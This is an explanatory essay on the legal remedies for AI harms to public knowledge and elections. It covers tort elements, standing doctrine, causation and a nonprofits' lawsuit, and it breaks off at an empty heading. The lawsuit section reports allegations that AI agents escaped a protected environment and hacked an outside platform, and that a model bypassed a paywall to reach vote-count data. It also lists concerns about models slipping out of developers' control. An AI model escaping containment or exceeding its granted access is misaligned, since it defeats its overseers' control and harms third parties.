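# Legal remedies for AI harms to public knowledge and democracy when no individual victim can be identified

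## Harms to shared goods and what a lawsuit normally requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can damage things that a whole society shares, such as reliable public information or an election whose result people accept, without injuring any one person badly enough to support a lawsuit. For example, someone can use a cloned voice to tell thousands of voters to stay home, or a popular chatbot can give out an old registration deadline for months. Courts are used to cases like car crashes and botched operations, where one person has lost something and another is answerable for it. Damage to a shared good has no particular victim, so lawyers have looked to other routes, including public nuisance (an old wrong against the community at large), suits by state governments, environmental law and election statutes. Each departs from the ordinary private lawsuit at some point, usually the requirement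 of a particular victim.

### Collective, epistemic and democratic goods

A collective good, such as clean air, is something many people share that nobody can divide among them or easily withhold from any of them. Economists usually call it a "public good" and apply two tests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and Richard Musgrave in 1959. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can practicably keep others from using it. A street light meets both tests. If Bob pays for one, he can't practicably stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her use leaves him as much light as before. People also can't opt out of a good like clean air, because they all breathe the same air even though they differ in how much pollution they will tolerate.

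An epistemic good is a collective good that consists in people's shared ability to find out what is true. A free online encyclopedia is an example. Looking up a date in it leaves no less for anyone else, and CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* makes the same point about knowledge in general. A democratic good is a collective good that consists in working self-government, such as an election whose result voters can trust. An honest count benefits the losing side and people who did not vote as much as it benefits the winners.

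These boundaries change over time. Radio broadcasts used to be open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude people who have not paid. Someone who can charge for access to a good has revenue to lose and therefore a reason to sue, while a good that is open to everyone has no such natural plaintiff.

### Why societal harm is not a sum of individual harms

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds of AI harm according to whose interest it is. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a Black man whom a biased facial recognition system misidentifies. Collective harm is the total of such harms across a group, whose members may have nothing in common except skin colour. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that society at large holds, which in this example is the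 interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. People have that interest whatever their colour and whether or not the system ever scans them.

Her second example best shows why adding up the individual harms does not yield the societal one. A firm collects personal data, builds psychological profiles and uses them to steer voters. Each manipulated voter suffers individual harm, and together they suffer collective harm. That total leaves out citizens who never saw the messages, although they too live under the government that the manipulated election produced. Consent widens the gap, because a user may have agreed to the data collection and have no complaint, while the firm uses what it learned from him to target somebody else. The individual harms can then be close to nil even though the damage to the election is large.

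Even an uninvolved citizen arguably has an interest of her own in a fair election, so a longer sum of individual interests might capture the harm. This objection has some philosophical force, but it makes little difference to a court. Every member of society would have the same interest, so no one would be identifiable as the person to whom the defendant owes something.

Smuha also explains why the individuals who do have a complaint seldom pursue it. AI systems are opaque, so people often do not know that anything has happened to them, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. When they do know, the loss to any one person is too small to justify the cost of a challenge, which she calls the threshold problem. The threshold problem is worse for public goods, because each person can benefit without paying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a good at 100 and it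 costs 150 to provide. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the good is not provided. A lawsuit to repair a damaged encyclopedia works the same way, because one person hires the lawyers and every reader benefits. With millions of beneficiaries instead of two, the temptation to wait for somebody else is stronger.

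### The elements of a tort claim

The default legal response to injury in the United States is the law of torts, the rules for remedying harm that one person wrongfully causes another outside any contract. Most of it is state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The usual claim is negligence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), written for members of Congress, sets out what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

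- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff some duty, typically to take reasonable care. Motorists owe this to pedestrians.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of it, for instance by looking at a phone instead of the road.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises, ordinarily to the body or to property. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as lost revenue.
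- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough that holding the defendant responsible is fair. Remote and unforeseeable consequences generally fall outside.

Other torts have different elements but still require a victim. Products liability, a form of strict liability, lets a person recover from the seller of a defective product without proving carelessness, but that person must still show an injury and its cause. Defamation requires a false statement that harms somebody's reputation, so it does not cover a false statement about the date of an election.

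Courts have not agreed whether software counts as a product, so it is partly unsettled how far these rules apply to AI developers. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to them, and its duty of care covers economic loss and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. In his example, a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under present doctrine the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, even though she can name the sum she lost. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to AI conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. This would help the defrauded customer but do little for a public whose sources of information have become slightly worse, because no member of that public has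 suffered anything much like a fraud.

A plaintiff who proves a tort can seek compensatory damages, which are money meant to make up for the harm. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a fence pays the owner $3,000. A court can award more for pain and suffering, and can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. It can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A civil penalty is money the defendant pays to a government for breaking a rule, and no victim has to show a loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats penalties and damages as separate levers on AI companies because penalties can follow a failure to comply, while damages are available only after harm occurs.

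### Why an evenly spread loss fails at the damage step

Suppose a company carelessly releases a writing tool, the tool fills a public encyclopedia with errors, and the company admits it owed a duty of care and breached it. A reader who sues must still show damage. She may have wasted ten minutes or come away with a false belief about a treaty, but neither is an injury to her body or property, and her position is no different from any other reader's.

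Putting a dollar value on the loss does not make the claim viable. If the errors cost a state's eight million adults $40 million in total, each has lost five dollars, far less than a lawsuit costs. The class action, in which many people bring their claims together in one case, exists partly for losses of this size, and would work well if the company had overcharged each reader by five dollars. But it pools claims that the members already have, which makes it a device for what Smuha calls collective harm. If the law does not recognise one reader's loss, combining eight million such losses does not create a claim.

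Van der Merwe and his co-authors, writing about AI policy, reach the same conclusion. They argue that tort law is useful while there is little regulation, and they expect it to handle cases such as an escaped computer worm that wrecks machines. They think it is poorly suited to damage to the information environment or interference with elections, because these harms do not easily translate into physical injury or property damage. They infer that even a perfectly calibrated tort regime would not deter such conduct enough.

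Some individuals will have a better claim. A voter kept from the polls by a false message has lost something definite, and the law may well put a value on her vote. But she could recover compensation only for that vote, and the doubt about the election result would remain for her and everyone else.

### Compensating victims and restoring a good

Compensation is based on what a person has lost, and that person may spend the money on anything. Restoration is based on the cost of returning the damaged thing to its earlier condition, and the money or labour goes into repairing it. With private property the two are usually equivalent, since $3,000 for a broken fence pays for mending it.

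When the harm is to a shared good, compensating people and restoring the good are separate remedies. In the encyclopedia example, full compensation would mean eight million payments of five dollars, and every error would remain. If editors could find and correct the errors for $2 million, restoration would cost a twentieth as much and repair the source for everyone, but readers would receive no money. A civil penalty would not compensate readers, and it would fund the repair only if a statute directed the proceeds there. An injunction could stop further damage and might also compel the company to correct the existing errors.

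Restoration is also limited by time. Editors can still correct an encyclopedia a month later, but once polling day has passed, a court cannot restore it, and the remaining remedies, such as a new vote, are drastic.

### Three test cases

Three simplified cases cover much of the range of these harms. They differ in how many people cause the damage, how quickly it occurs and how easily anyone can trace it.

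| Case | What happens | Who does it | Pace | What an investigator could trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-call case | One actor uses a cloned voice to tell a state's voters not to vote | A single actor, on purpose | Sudden: hours or days before the vote | The calls, back to their source; much less easily, the voters who stayed home because of them |
| Wrong-answers case | One widely used AI assistant answers questions about candidates and voting rules wrongly at a measurable rate | A single company, with no wish to mislead | Steady, over a whole campaign | The error rate, by testing; hardly ever the voters it misled |
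| Flooded-source case | Thousands of unrelated users fill a shared reference source with unreliable generated text | Thousands of people, most of them meaning no harm | Gradual, over months or years | Individual edits, sometimes; seldom the AI tool behind them or any one user's share of the damage |

The fake-call case closely resembles the real robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Of the three cases, it looks most like an ordinary wrong, because it has a culprit, a date and a list of numbers dialled.

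*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, measured how often chatbots give voters wrong answers. In June 2026, the researchers asked six leading models typical voter questions about ten US states. Of the 900 English answers, 29 percent fell short in some way. About 16 percent were basically right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Another 12 percent were outdated or false, and the study considers these capable of seriously misleading a voter. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for Meta's model. Across all six models, 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete in English and 55 percent in Spanish. These error rates probably overstate the national problem,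 because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, litigation or controversy. They also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces instead of the apps that voters use.

A second study found far fewer errors. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 about 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained a verifiable factual error, and that by early 2026, across 402 answers, none did. Yet when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9 percent of the time. The early 2026 round covered only three states and a narrower set of questions, which may explain much of the gap between the studies. The rest depends on whether an omission counts as an error, which also matters in court. A false deadline is an untrue statement,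 but a list of four of nine candidates contains nothing false, so a claimant would need to show that the company had a duty to say more. In the wrong-answers case, "wrongly" therefore means false or outdated, and an answer that is only incomplete supports a weaker claim.

Wikipedia is the model for the flooded-source case. In August 2025, its volunteer editors let administrators delete obviously machine-written, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. On March 20, 2026, they extended their ban on generating new articles from scratch to cover generated content in existing articles, as *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own prose. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated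 Content* reports that the change followed months in which reports about AI text had overwhelmed the editors.

AI-generated material strains shared sources of knowledge by overloading the people who review contributions. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, describes Wikipedia, open-source software and the scientific literature as information commons that depend on people to check contributions and accept or reject them. He compares the flow of generated material to an attack that knocks out a website by swamping it with requests. Readers cannot use up an encyclopedia, but it can still decline because checking it takes volunteers' time. Williams grants that AI also brings useful and even ground-breaking contributions, so a court could not treat everyone who submits generated text as a wrongdoer. This evidence covers the editors' workload but not how much false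 text has got past them and stayed in front of readers, which is harder to measure.

Wikipedia, the flooded source, can also contribute to the assistants' wrong answers. It accounted for 12.3 percent of the 3,481 links that the assistants cited in the States United study, and they relied on it most for questions about candidates. A false sentence that an anonymous user pastes into an article can therefore reach a voter as an answer from a company's assistant. A claimant who sues over that answer faces a single company rather than thousands of contributors.

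## Who may sue when everyone is harmed equally

Anyone who sues a company needs standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court, and judges decide this before they ask whether the company did anything wrong. In US federal courts, the rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which gives judges power over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes those words to mean disputes in which the plaintiff has a personal stake. A plaintiff with standing can still lose because no law forbids what the defendant did, and a company can break the law without anyone having standing to sue over it in federal court.

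### The federal test

Courts usually take the test from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1992. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife officials before they support projects that could threaten a protected species with extinction. In 1986 the government limited this duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas, and an environmental group sued on behalf of its members. One member had visited Egypt to see where the Nile crocodile lives. Another had been to Sri Lanka, hoping to see elephants and leopards. Both believed that projects with American backing threatened these animals, and both intended to go back. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, set out three requirements:

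- **Injury in fact.** The plaintiff has suffered a harm, or is about to, that is concrete (it really exists) and particularized (it affects her personally).
- **Traceability.** The harm comes from the defendant's conduct and not from the independent choice of somebody else.
- **Redressability.** A ruling in her favour would probably cure or reduce the harm.

The two travellers failed at the first step because neither had planned a trip, and a wish to return some day did not make the harm imminent.

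The group also argued that Congress had solved the problem by letting "any person" sue to enforce the Act, but the Court rejected this too. Someone who complains only that officials are not following the law, and who would gain no more from a ruling than the public at large, has a generalized grievance, which federal courts will not hear. Scalia reasoned that the Constitution gives the President the job of seeing that the laws are carried out, and that Congress cannot transfer that job to the courts by calling the public's interest in lawful government a right of each citizen.

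A large number of victims does not by itself defeat standing. If a factory poisons a town's water and ten thousand residents fall ill, each has a personal injury. Standing is harder to establish when people share a single interest that nobody holds separately, as is usual with a collective good. In *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), Democratic voters in Wisconsin challenged the state's legislative map, which they said Republicans had drawn to waste Democratic votes. The Court held that a voter can sue over the weight of his own vote in his own district, but that his wish for a fairly composed legislature is a collective political interest, which does not give him standing.

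Defenders of the rule say that complaints shared by everyone belong in politics, where everyone has a vote. That argument is reasonable for a dispute over wildlife policy but weaker when the damage is to the information people use to vote, because the process meant to address the complaint has itself been damaged. Federal courts have not made an exception for such cases.

### False files and other people's speech

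*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how closely the Court examines each plaintiff's loss when the harm is bad information. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold businesses an add-on that flagged any consumer whose first and last names matched an entry on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned of his flag when a dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued for himself and 8,184 others under a federal statute that requires reasonable care to keep credit files accurate.

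TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to outside businesses during the seven months at issue. The Court held that these people had standing because telling a third party that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation, and no justice disputed that result. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any business in that period. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to people insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. The Court held, five to four, that they could not recover damages even though Congress had given them a right to sue.

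A second claim concerned letters TransUnion had sent to consumers in a confusing format. It failed for everyone except Ramirez, because there was no evidence that any other class member had opened the letters, let alone relied on them.

Under this reasoning, probably only a few voters in the wrong-answers case have standing. A woman who misses the registration deadline because an AI assistant gave her the wrong date has lost her chance to vote, which is a concrete and personal injury. A man who gets the same wrong answer but checks it elsewhere has probably lost nothing that a federal court will recognise. Since *TransUnion*, every class member must have standing to recover damages, so he could not recover them through her class action.

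She may also have trouble getting a court to order the company to fix its assistant. Standing for damages requires a past injury, but standing for an injunction requires a likely future one, and a voter who has been misled once will probably check next time. The federal appeals court for the western states partly addressed this problem in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), a case about wipes sold as flushable. It held that a deceived shopper can seek an injunction because she can no longer rely on the label. That reasoning might extend to someone who wants to use an AI assistant for voting questions but cannot trust it.

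A claimant might instead assert an interest in the flow of information itself, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is a serious obstacle. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Platforms had removed some of the users' own posts, but the Court held, six to three, that the users had not linked those removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had begun doing so before much of the alleged pressure. The plaintiffs also had not shown that the officials were likely to cause further removals, so an injunction would not have helped them.

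The plaintiffs also argued that they had a right to hear what other people would have posted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over the censorship of anyone whose speech interested him. Listeners do have a constitutional right to receive information, but the Court has found an injury only where the listener has a specific connection to the speaker, as when professors invited a foreign scholar and the government kept him out. The readers of a flooded encyclopedia have no such connection to its contributors. Their claim is also weaker because they object to text that somebody added, and the right to hear speech does not obviously include a right to be free of bad speech.

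### Information that a statute promises

In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that voters had standing to sue over missing information. The plaintiffs opposed the views of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, and believed that it met the legal definition of a political committee, which would have required it to publish its donors and campaign spending. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws, disagreed and dismissed their complaint. The Court let the voters challenge the dismissal because they lacked information that, on their reading, a statute entitled them to, and that would have helped them judge candidates.

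Every other voter lacked the same information. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, answered that a harm can be widely shared and still concrete. The cases that courts turn away usually involve harms that are abstract as well as shared, such as a general concern that officials obey the law. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that a harm common to all voters is a generalized grievance even when it is concrete.

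The decision gives legislatures a way to create standing. If a statute required AI companies to publish how often their assistants answer voting questions wrongly, and a company refused, a voter who wanted the figures would have an argument much like the one in *Akins*. If she won, she would get the figures, but the wrong answers could continue. The *TransUnion* majority treated public disclosure laws as a separate category and did not overrule *Akins*, but it also expected plaintiffs denied required information to show some consequence of not having it. A voter would therefore have a stronger case if she explained how she meant to use the figures.

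An older case suggests a stronger kind of statute. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling any person, because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Black woman posed as a renter to test a landlord, who falsely told her that he had no apartments. She had standing even though she never meant to rent one, because the landlord had violated her statutory right to truthful information. Her white fellow tester, who was told the truth, did not have standing. On this model, a legislature could give each voter a right not to receive false information about when and how to vote. It is uncertain how much of *Havens* survives *TransUnion*. The Court took up the question of whether testers have standing in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* in 2023, but dismissed the case as moot.

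### Candidates and election rules

*Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, decided in January 2026, gives candidates standing because they have more at stake in an election than voters do. Illinois counts postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after Election Day if voters sent them in time. Michael Bost, a Republican congressman, and two nominees for presidential elector argued that federal law forbids this. The lower courts dismissed the suit because none of the three plaintiffs had shown that late ballots would hurt them.

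The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that candidates have a personal interest in the rules for counting votes in their own elections, whether or not those rules reduce their chances or raise their costs. He compared them to runners in a 100-metre race that the organisers unexpectedly lengthen to 105 metres. The change deprives all the runners of the race they entered, including those who would have lost anyway. He also recognised that a winner suffers when the public doubts the result. Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed only with the outcome and would have relied on the money Bost spent monitoring the longer count. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that voters share the interest in a fair count, which makes it a generalized grievance.

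*Bost* comes unusually close to recognising that a particular person can defend a democratic good in court. Its reach is still limited, because an AI assistant that gives out the wrong deadline has not changed a rule for counting votes. A candidate whose name the assistant leaves out has a more ordinary argument, that she lost publicity her rivals received. A candidate suing over either error would also need a law that the company had broken. Bost relied on federal election statutes, but it is much less clear which law entitles a candidate to appear in a chatbot's answer.

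### Organisations that spend their own money

An organisation can sue in federal court on behalf of a member who would have standing alone, as the environmental group in *Lujan* tried to do. It can also sue over its own losses. In *Havens*, the plaintiffs included the testers and a nonprofit that counselled people looking for homes. The Court let the nonprofit sue because the landlord's false answers had interfered with its counselling.

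Advocacy groups later relied on *Havens* to argue that they had standing whenever a defendant's conduct made them divert money from other work. The Court rejected this broad reading in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to ease access to the abortion drug mifepristone. They said they had spent money on studies, petitions and public campaigns instead of their other priorities. The Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's conduct. It added that the lack of a better plaintiff is no reason to find standing, since some disputes belong to the political process.

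The Court explained *Havens* by comparing the housing nonprofit to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying defective goods. Similarly, a charity that runs a voter helpline and uses an AI assistant to look up deadlines could argue that the company supplied it with a defective product, which led its staff to give callers wrong dates. A group that publishes a report on the assistant's errors is more like the medical associations. A charity that never uses the assistant but must answer hundreds of calls from people whom the assistant has confused falls between the two. It has a fair argument because the company's errors have made its service more expensive to provide, but the Court did not settle this point in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*.

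### State courts

Article III binds only federal courts, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that state courts need not follow its limits even when they decide questions of federal law. Many states choose to apply something close to the *Lujan* test, but others do not. North Carolina's Supreme Court rejected the federal injury requirement in *Committee to Elect Dan Forest v. Employees Political Action Committee* (2021). A group had broadcast a television advertisement without the on-screen disclosure that state law required, and the statute let the opposing candidate, Forest, sue. He had won his election and proved no harm, but the court held that he did not need to prove any because the legislature had given him the right to sue.

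Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the majority had closed the federal courts to some people with a right to sue under federal consumer statutes but had not removed that right, so state courts might become the only place for such claims. A company gains little by moving such a case to federal court, because the federal judge must send it back if the plaintiff lacks standing.

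California has its own rule on who may sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Anyone could once sue under it for the general public, whether injured or not. In 2004 the state's voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property through the practice. The California Supreme Court applied this requirement to organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had used staff time to help its members deal with an insurer's referral policy. The court held that an organisation meets the requirement if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. Spending on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count.

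### The nonprofits' suit against AI companies

Four nonprofits sued some of the largest AI developers under this statute on November 12, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, who was attorney general of New Jersey until January 2026. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies that use the name Super Intelligence.

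Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the allegation that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. The plaintiffs list other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and a model that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. They then quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that the future of AI goes very badly at about 25 percent. Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

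The legal argument turns these dangers into unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs name five:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across the board
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
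- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that may slip out of their developers' control

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. A private person suing directly for public nuisance must normally show a special injury, different from the public's, but the Unfair Competition Law may offer a way around that rule.

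*Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), drawing on the Associated Press, reports that the plaintiffs claim standing because they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports such a diversion specifically by Irreplaceable. The claim closely follows the *Aetna* decision, but it would probably fail in federal court because it also resembles the spending that the Supreme Court rejected as a basis for standing in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. The danger of a catastrophe would not help the plaintiffs much there either, because although each person has a personal interest in their own life, a federal judge would want the threat to be imminent.

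The plaintiffs ask for two injunctions, according to EconoTimes. The first would bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint. The second would stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Other accounts describe a broader demand. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to prohibit any additional models. Under the narrower version, a company could still release a cheaper model that was no more capable than its existing ones.

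Meta declined to comment, and Claims Journal reports that the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny, which found no ruling either. Dino, writing on November 17, reports no further step, so in mid-November the case had only just begun and nobody had tested the standing argument.

The companies could contest standing in at least two ways. They could argue that warning people about AI is the ordinary work of a group like the Alliance for Secure AI, so the group diverted no resources to do it. That argument would be weaker against Public Citizen, which works on many other subjects. They could also argue that the voters who passed Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, so California should follow the stricter federal decision issued in 2024, a year after *Aetna*. California's courts could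 answer that the state's high court has already interpreted the phrase for organisations under this statute.

### Whether the same route would carry a claim about public knowledge

On standing alone, a claim about public knowledge could do at least as well as the nonprofits' claim. Suppose an assistant keeps giving out an old registration deadline, and a voter education charity spends 300 staff hours, at $40 an hour, correcting it. The charity has lost $12,000 defending a mission it already had, which fits *Aetna*. Its loss is also easier to prove than the cost of preparing for a future catastrophe.

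The charity would not have to limit its request to its own $12,000. The California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a private plaintiff with standing under the statute can seek a public injunction, an order whose main purpose is to protect the general public from future harm. A small loss to one organisation could therefore support an order that the company correct its answers for every voter in the state. The main attraction of this route for diffuse informational harm is that the plaintiff needs a loss to bring the case, but the size of that loss does not determine the remedy.

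The charity would have more trouble showing that the company broke the rule. The nonprofits can point to hacking, which criminal statutes forbid, but giving out an outdated deadline by mistake may violate no statute. The charity would have to call the practice unfair, a word that California courts have not defined consistently, or fraudulent, which means likely to deceive the public. Private plaintiffs who allege deception must generally show that they themselves relied on the false statement. A subscriber who paid for the assistant because the company advertised its accuracy could show this and perhaps recover part of her subscription fee, but most people use such assistants for free and have lost no money.

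Private plaintiffs under this statute also cannot recover money for repairs. They can obtain injunctions and restitution, which returns what the defendant took from them, but not damages. Those remedies may be enough in the wrong-answers case, because the company can correct its own assistant. In the flooded-source case, repair is the main expense, and an order against an AI developer would leave the false text in place. The requirement that plaintiffs have lost money or property is a further problem in that case. The foundation that hosts Wikipedia has a payroll and could show extra costs, but volunteers do most of the checking. Their lost time is the most direct harm, and the statute probably does not count it because nobody was paying them.

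## Proving that AI damaged public knowledge or an election

A plaintiff who has standing must still prove that the defendant caused the harm. A plausible account of the link is enough early in a case, but at trial she needs evidence, and for harm to public knowledge or elections most of that evidence comes from social science. Researchers have run large experiments on whether AI changes voters' opinions, audited chatbots' answers about the news, and estimated how much of the web's text was written by machines. A judge can learn a lot about a population from this work but very little about any one person in it, and the ordinary rules of causation concern individuals.

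### The legal tests

The usual test for causation is the but-for test of negligence law, under which the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a civil case she must show that this is more likely than not, so she usually recovers her whole loss if the probability is 51 percent but recovers nothing if it is 49 percent.

The but-for test can excuse a defendant when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire that a railway had started merged with another fire and burned a landowner's property. Under a strict but-for test, the railway could have escaped liability because the other fire might have done the same damage. The court instead asked whether the railway's fire was a substantial factor. Courts have since applied this test to harms with many contributors, such as illness caused by several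 manufacturers' asbestos, and a New Mexico court applied it in the state's public nuisance case against Meta. However, California's standard instruction tells jurors that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial and that, in most cases, conduct does not count if the same harm would have occurred without it. A company whose assistant repeated an outdated deadline that was already on dozens of websites would argue that the same harm would have occurred anyway.

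Sometimes a plaintiff knows which product harmed her but not who made it. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers developed cancers that they blamed on diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug their mothers took to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had sold DES, and the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 that they could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each maker would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it had not supplied the pills.

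This rule might help in the flooded-source case, where nobody can easily tell which company's model wrote a given passage. But it relieved the *Sindell* plaintiffs only of identifying the maker, and they still had to prove that DES had made them ill. The rule also depended on every company's pills carrying much the same risk, which made market share a fair estimate of each company's share of the harm. AI models differ much more. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, OpenAI's model answered voting questions accurately and completely far more often than Meta's, so dividing damages by number of users would overcharge the more accurate company. A court could adjust each share for measured error rates, but that would go beyond *Sindell*, which many states have not adopted.

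### Three thousand votes and no identifiable voter

Suppose a million people vote in an election between candidates A and B, and 100,000 of them have consulted an AI assistant that favours A. A good experiment shows that the assistant raises A's support among its users from 50 to 53 percent. About 3,000 votes therefore moved from B to A.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's users, as they voted | 53,000 | 47,000 |
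| The same users, had they not consulted it | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| All other voters | 449,000 | 451,000 |
| Actual result | 502,000 | 498,000 |
| Result without the assistant | 499,000 | 501,000 |

If one of the 100,000 users sues, the chance that the assistant changed her vote is about 3 percent. If she voted for A, it rises to nearly 6 percent, because the 3,000 users it moved are among the 53,000 who voted for A. Both figures are minimums, since the 3 points are a net shift and some users may have moved the other way, but they are far below the 50 percent she needs. She could testify that the assistant changed her mind, but people often misjudge why they hold an opinion. If all 100,000 users sued separately on this evidence, all of them would lose, even though there is good evidence that the assistant changed about 3,000 votes.

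This problem also arises in cases about toxic chemicals, where lawyers separate general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's disease. Many courts accept population studies as proof of specific causation only if exposure more than doubles the risk, because then more than half of the exposed patients would not otherwise have fallen ill. The assistant raised support for A by about a twentieth, far less than doubling it.

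Joining the users' claims in a class action may not help. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a plan to try a sample of discrimination claims and multiply the average award across the class. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it let meatpacking workers use a sample to estimate how long they spent putting on protective gear, because each worker could have used the same sample in his own suit. A voter who used the persuasion experiment in her own suit would prove only a 3 percent chance and lose, so *Tyson* gives the class little support.

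Legal scholars have proposed basing damages on the probability of harm. David Rosenberg argued in 1984 that companies responsible for mass exposures should pay each exposed person in proportion to the chance that the exposure had caused her illness. If a court valued a diverted vote at $1,000, the company in the example would pay $3 million, or $30 to each of the 100,000 users. The company would then pay for all the harm it caused, but 97,000 people whose votes were not diverted would receive money, and the 3,000 whose votes were diverted would receive far too little. Courts have mostly declined to adopt this rule on their own. Many states do compensate patients whose doctors reduced their chance of survival, but they have generally kept that exception to medical cases. A legislature could go further by making the conduct itself unlawful, with a fixed sum for every voter the company exposed.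 The plaintiffs would then not have to prove any effect on votes, though in federal court they would still need to show a concrete injury under *TransUnion*.

Candidate B can use the group evidence because she does not have to say which voters moved. On the table's figures, she would have won by 2,000 votes. She must prove that the assistant moved more than 2,000 votes, and the margin of error makes this difficult. If the experiment put the shift anywhere between 1 and 5 points, the company would point to the lower end, at which A still wins. A government seeking a penalty or an injunction may not have to prove that the result changed or identify any voter.

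This kind of proof is easier in the fake-call case. Ballots are secret, but American states record who voted, so an investigator with the list of numbers dialled could compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who were not. If the caller picked the numbers roughly at random, the gap would be a good estimate of how many people stayed home because of the call, but it would not identify them.

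### Experiments on persuasion

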